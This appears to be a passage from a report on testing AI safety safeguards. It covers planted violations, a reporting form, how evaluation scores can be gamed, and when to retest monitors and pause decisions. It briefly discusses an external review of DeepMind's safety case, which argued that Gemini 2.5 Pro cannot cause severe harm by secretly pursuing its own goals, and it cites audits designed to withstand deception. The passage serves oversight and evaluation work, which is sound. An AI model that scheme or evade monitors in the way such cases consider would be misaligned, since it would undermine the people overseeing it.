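If the results conflict, the evaluator should find out why before combining them. The government's *Magenta Book* recommends organising findings by question rather than by method, and looking for explanations when they disagree. Suppose planted cases show a 30 per cent chance of a pause, but announcing a higher chance to a random half of teams doesn't reduce their violations. The team leads may not believe the announcement, or a pause may matter less to them than the evaluator assumed. A survey of perceived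 risk could help distinguish these explanations.

### A reporting form

Filling in a short form for each test makes it harder to present evidence about one link as evidence about the whole safeguard. This form reports the directors' decisions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A team lead who skips the safety test faces at least a 20% chance of a pause |
| Party to be deterred | Leads of teams with large training runs |
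| Link tested | Decision |
| Method | Ten planted cases, which directors could not tell from real ones |
| Result | Six pauses ordered within the four-hour limit (95% interval 31 to 83%) |
| Date | 3 August to 27 November 2026, under version 4 of the pause policy |
| Who tested | An outside evaluator, who chose the cases and saw all the records |
| What remains untested | Expensive runs, release weeks and team leads' expectations |

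The last field matters most to a reader deciding whether to rely on the safeguard. GAO could close its air marshal recommendation without an estimate of deterrence, and a form like this would have listed that estimate as missing.

An outside review of a real safety case shows what happens when such details are unclear. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on the model's release. The case also didn't define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition.

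They also challenged one of its premises, that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. One of their counterexamples was Knight Capital, where nobody had hidden anything. They recommended that a safety case state which decision it supports, how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. The form should state these too.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. Its member companies have an interest in keeping control of testing, but the argument is reasonable, because an outsider who visits twice a year can't check every software change. Barrett and colleagues propose that staff who didn't write the safety case look for flaws first, and that outsiders do so afterwards.

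*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If the "who tested" field included the level, readers could see how hard it would have been for the company to mislead the auditor.

### When the score becomes a target

People who know how an evaluator will score them may improve the score without improving the safeguard. Suppose the company pays the safety office a bonus for the share of planted alerts that reach a director. Staff start forwarding almost everything, and escalation rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The directors, who now receive many more false alarms, pause only 35 per cent of real violations instead of 60. The whole chain falls from 0.30 to

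0.8 × 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

The office earns its bonus even though the threat is weaker. Rewarding the result for the whole chain would avoid this problem, but the company could still improve that result by planting easier violations. Someone outside the company should therefore choose some of the violations to plant.

Requiring a safety case to reach a target for overall confidence, such as 95 per cent, would also give a company a reason to leave doubts out. Barrett and colleagues note that when an evaluator multiplies confidence across claims, adding any uncertain claim lowers overall confidence, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one.

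Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases more broadly. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the company retires the system. Their reply depends on developers being willing to record evidence against their own case, which the "what remains untested" field is meant to prompt.

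### How often to retest

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to plan regular reassessments before they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. The time between tests, plus the time needed for repairs, should be shorter than the time the safeguard takes to become too weak. Clymer and colleagues reason similarly, having the developer forecast risk a month ahead and assuming it can fix a problem in that time. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time the developer would really need.

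In the invented example, the threat fails if the directors' chance of ordering a pause drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If that chance falls by 0.02 a month as experienced directors leave, the drop takes ten months. Training replacements takes two months, so the evaluator has to notice the decline within eight. Ten cases are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.4 reliably, so it would be better to plant a few cases every month and watch the trend.

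A fixed schedule isn't enough, because a single change can make an earlier result obsolete.

| Change | What to retest | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or monitor | Detection | Before relying on the monitor |
| An update to the training or login software | Execution | Before the next large run |
| New directors or reporting lines | Escalation and decision | Within a month |
| A release deadline or a rival's launch | Decision | During the busy period |
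| News that someone broke the rule without penalty | Perceived risk | Within weeks |
| No known change | Every link | Every three months |

These intervals are starting points, and the company should shorten them if results vary widely between tests. It should repeat a randomised experiment when the penalty or the kind of work changes substantially, rather than every month, which would cost too much and might lead staff to ignore announcements.

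Developers also have to consider changes they make on purpose. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noted that the company relied on a model being weak in some abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, that also make AI products more useful. Developers will keep trying to improve those abilities, so a test of an older model may soon be poor evidence about the current one. When a change like this makes a result out of date, the evaluator should move that link to the "what remains untested" field until somebody retests it.
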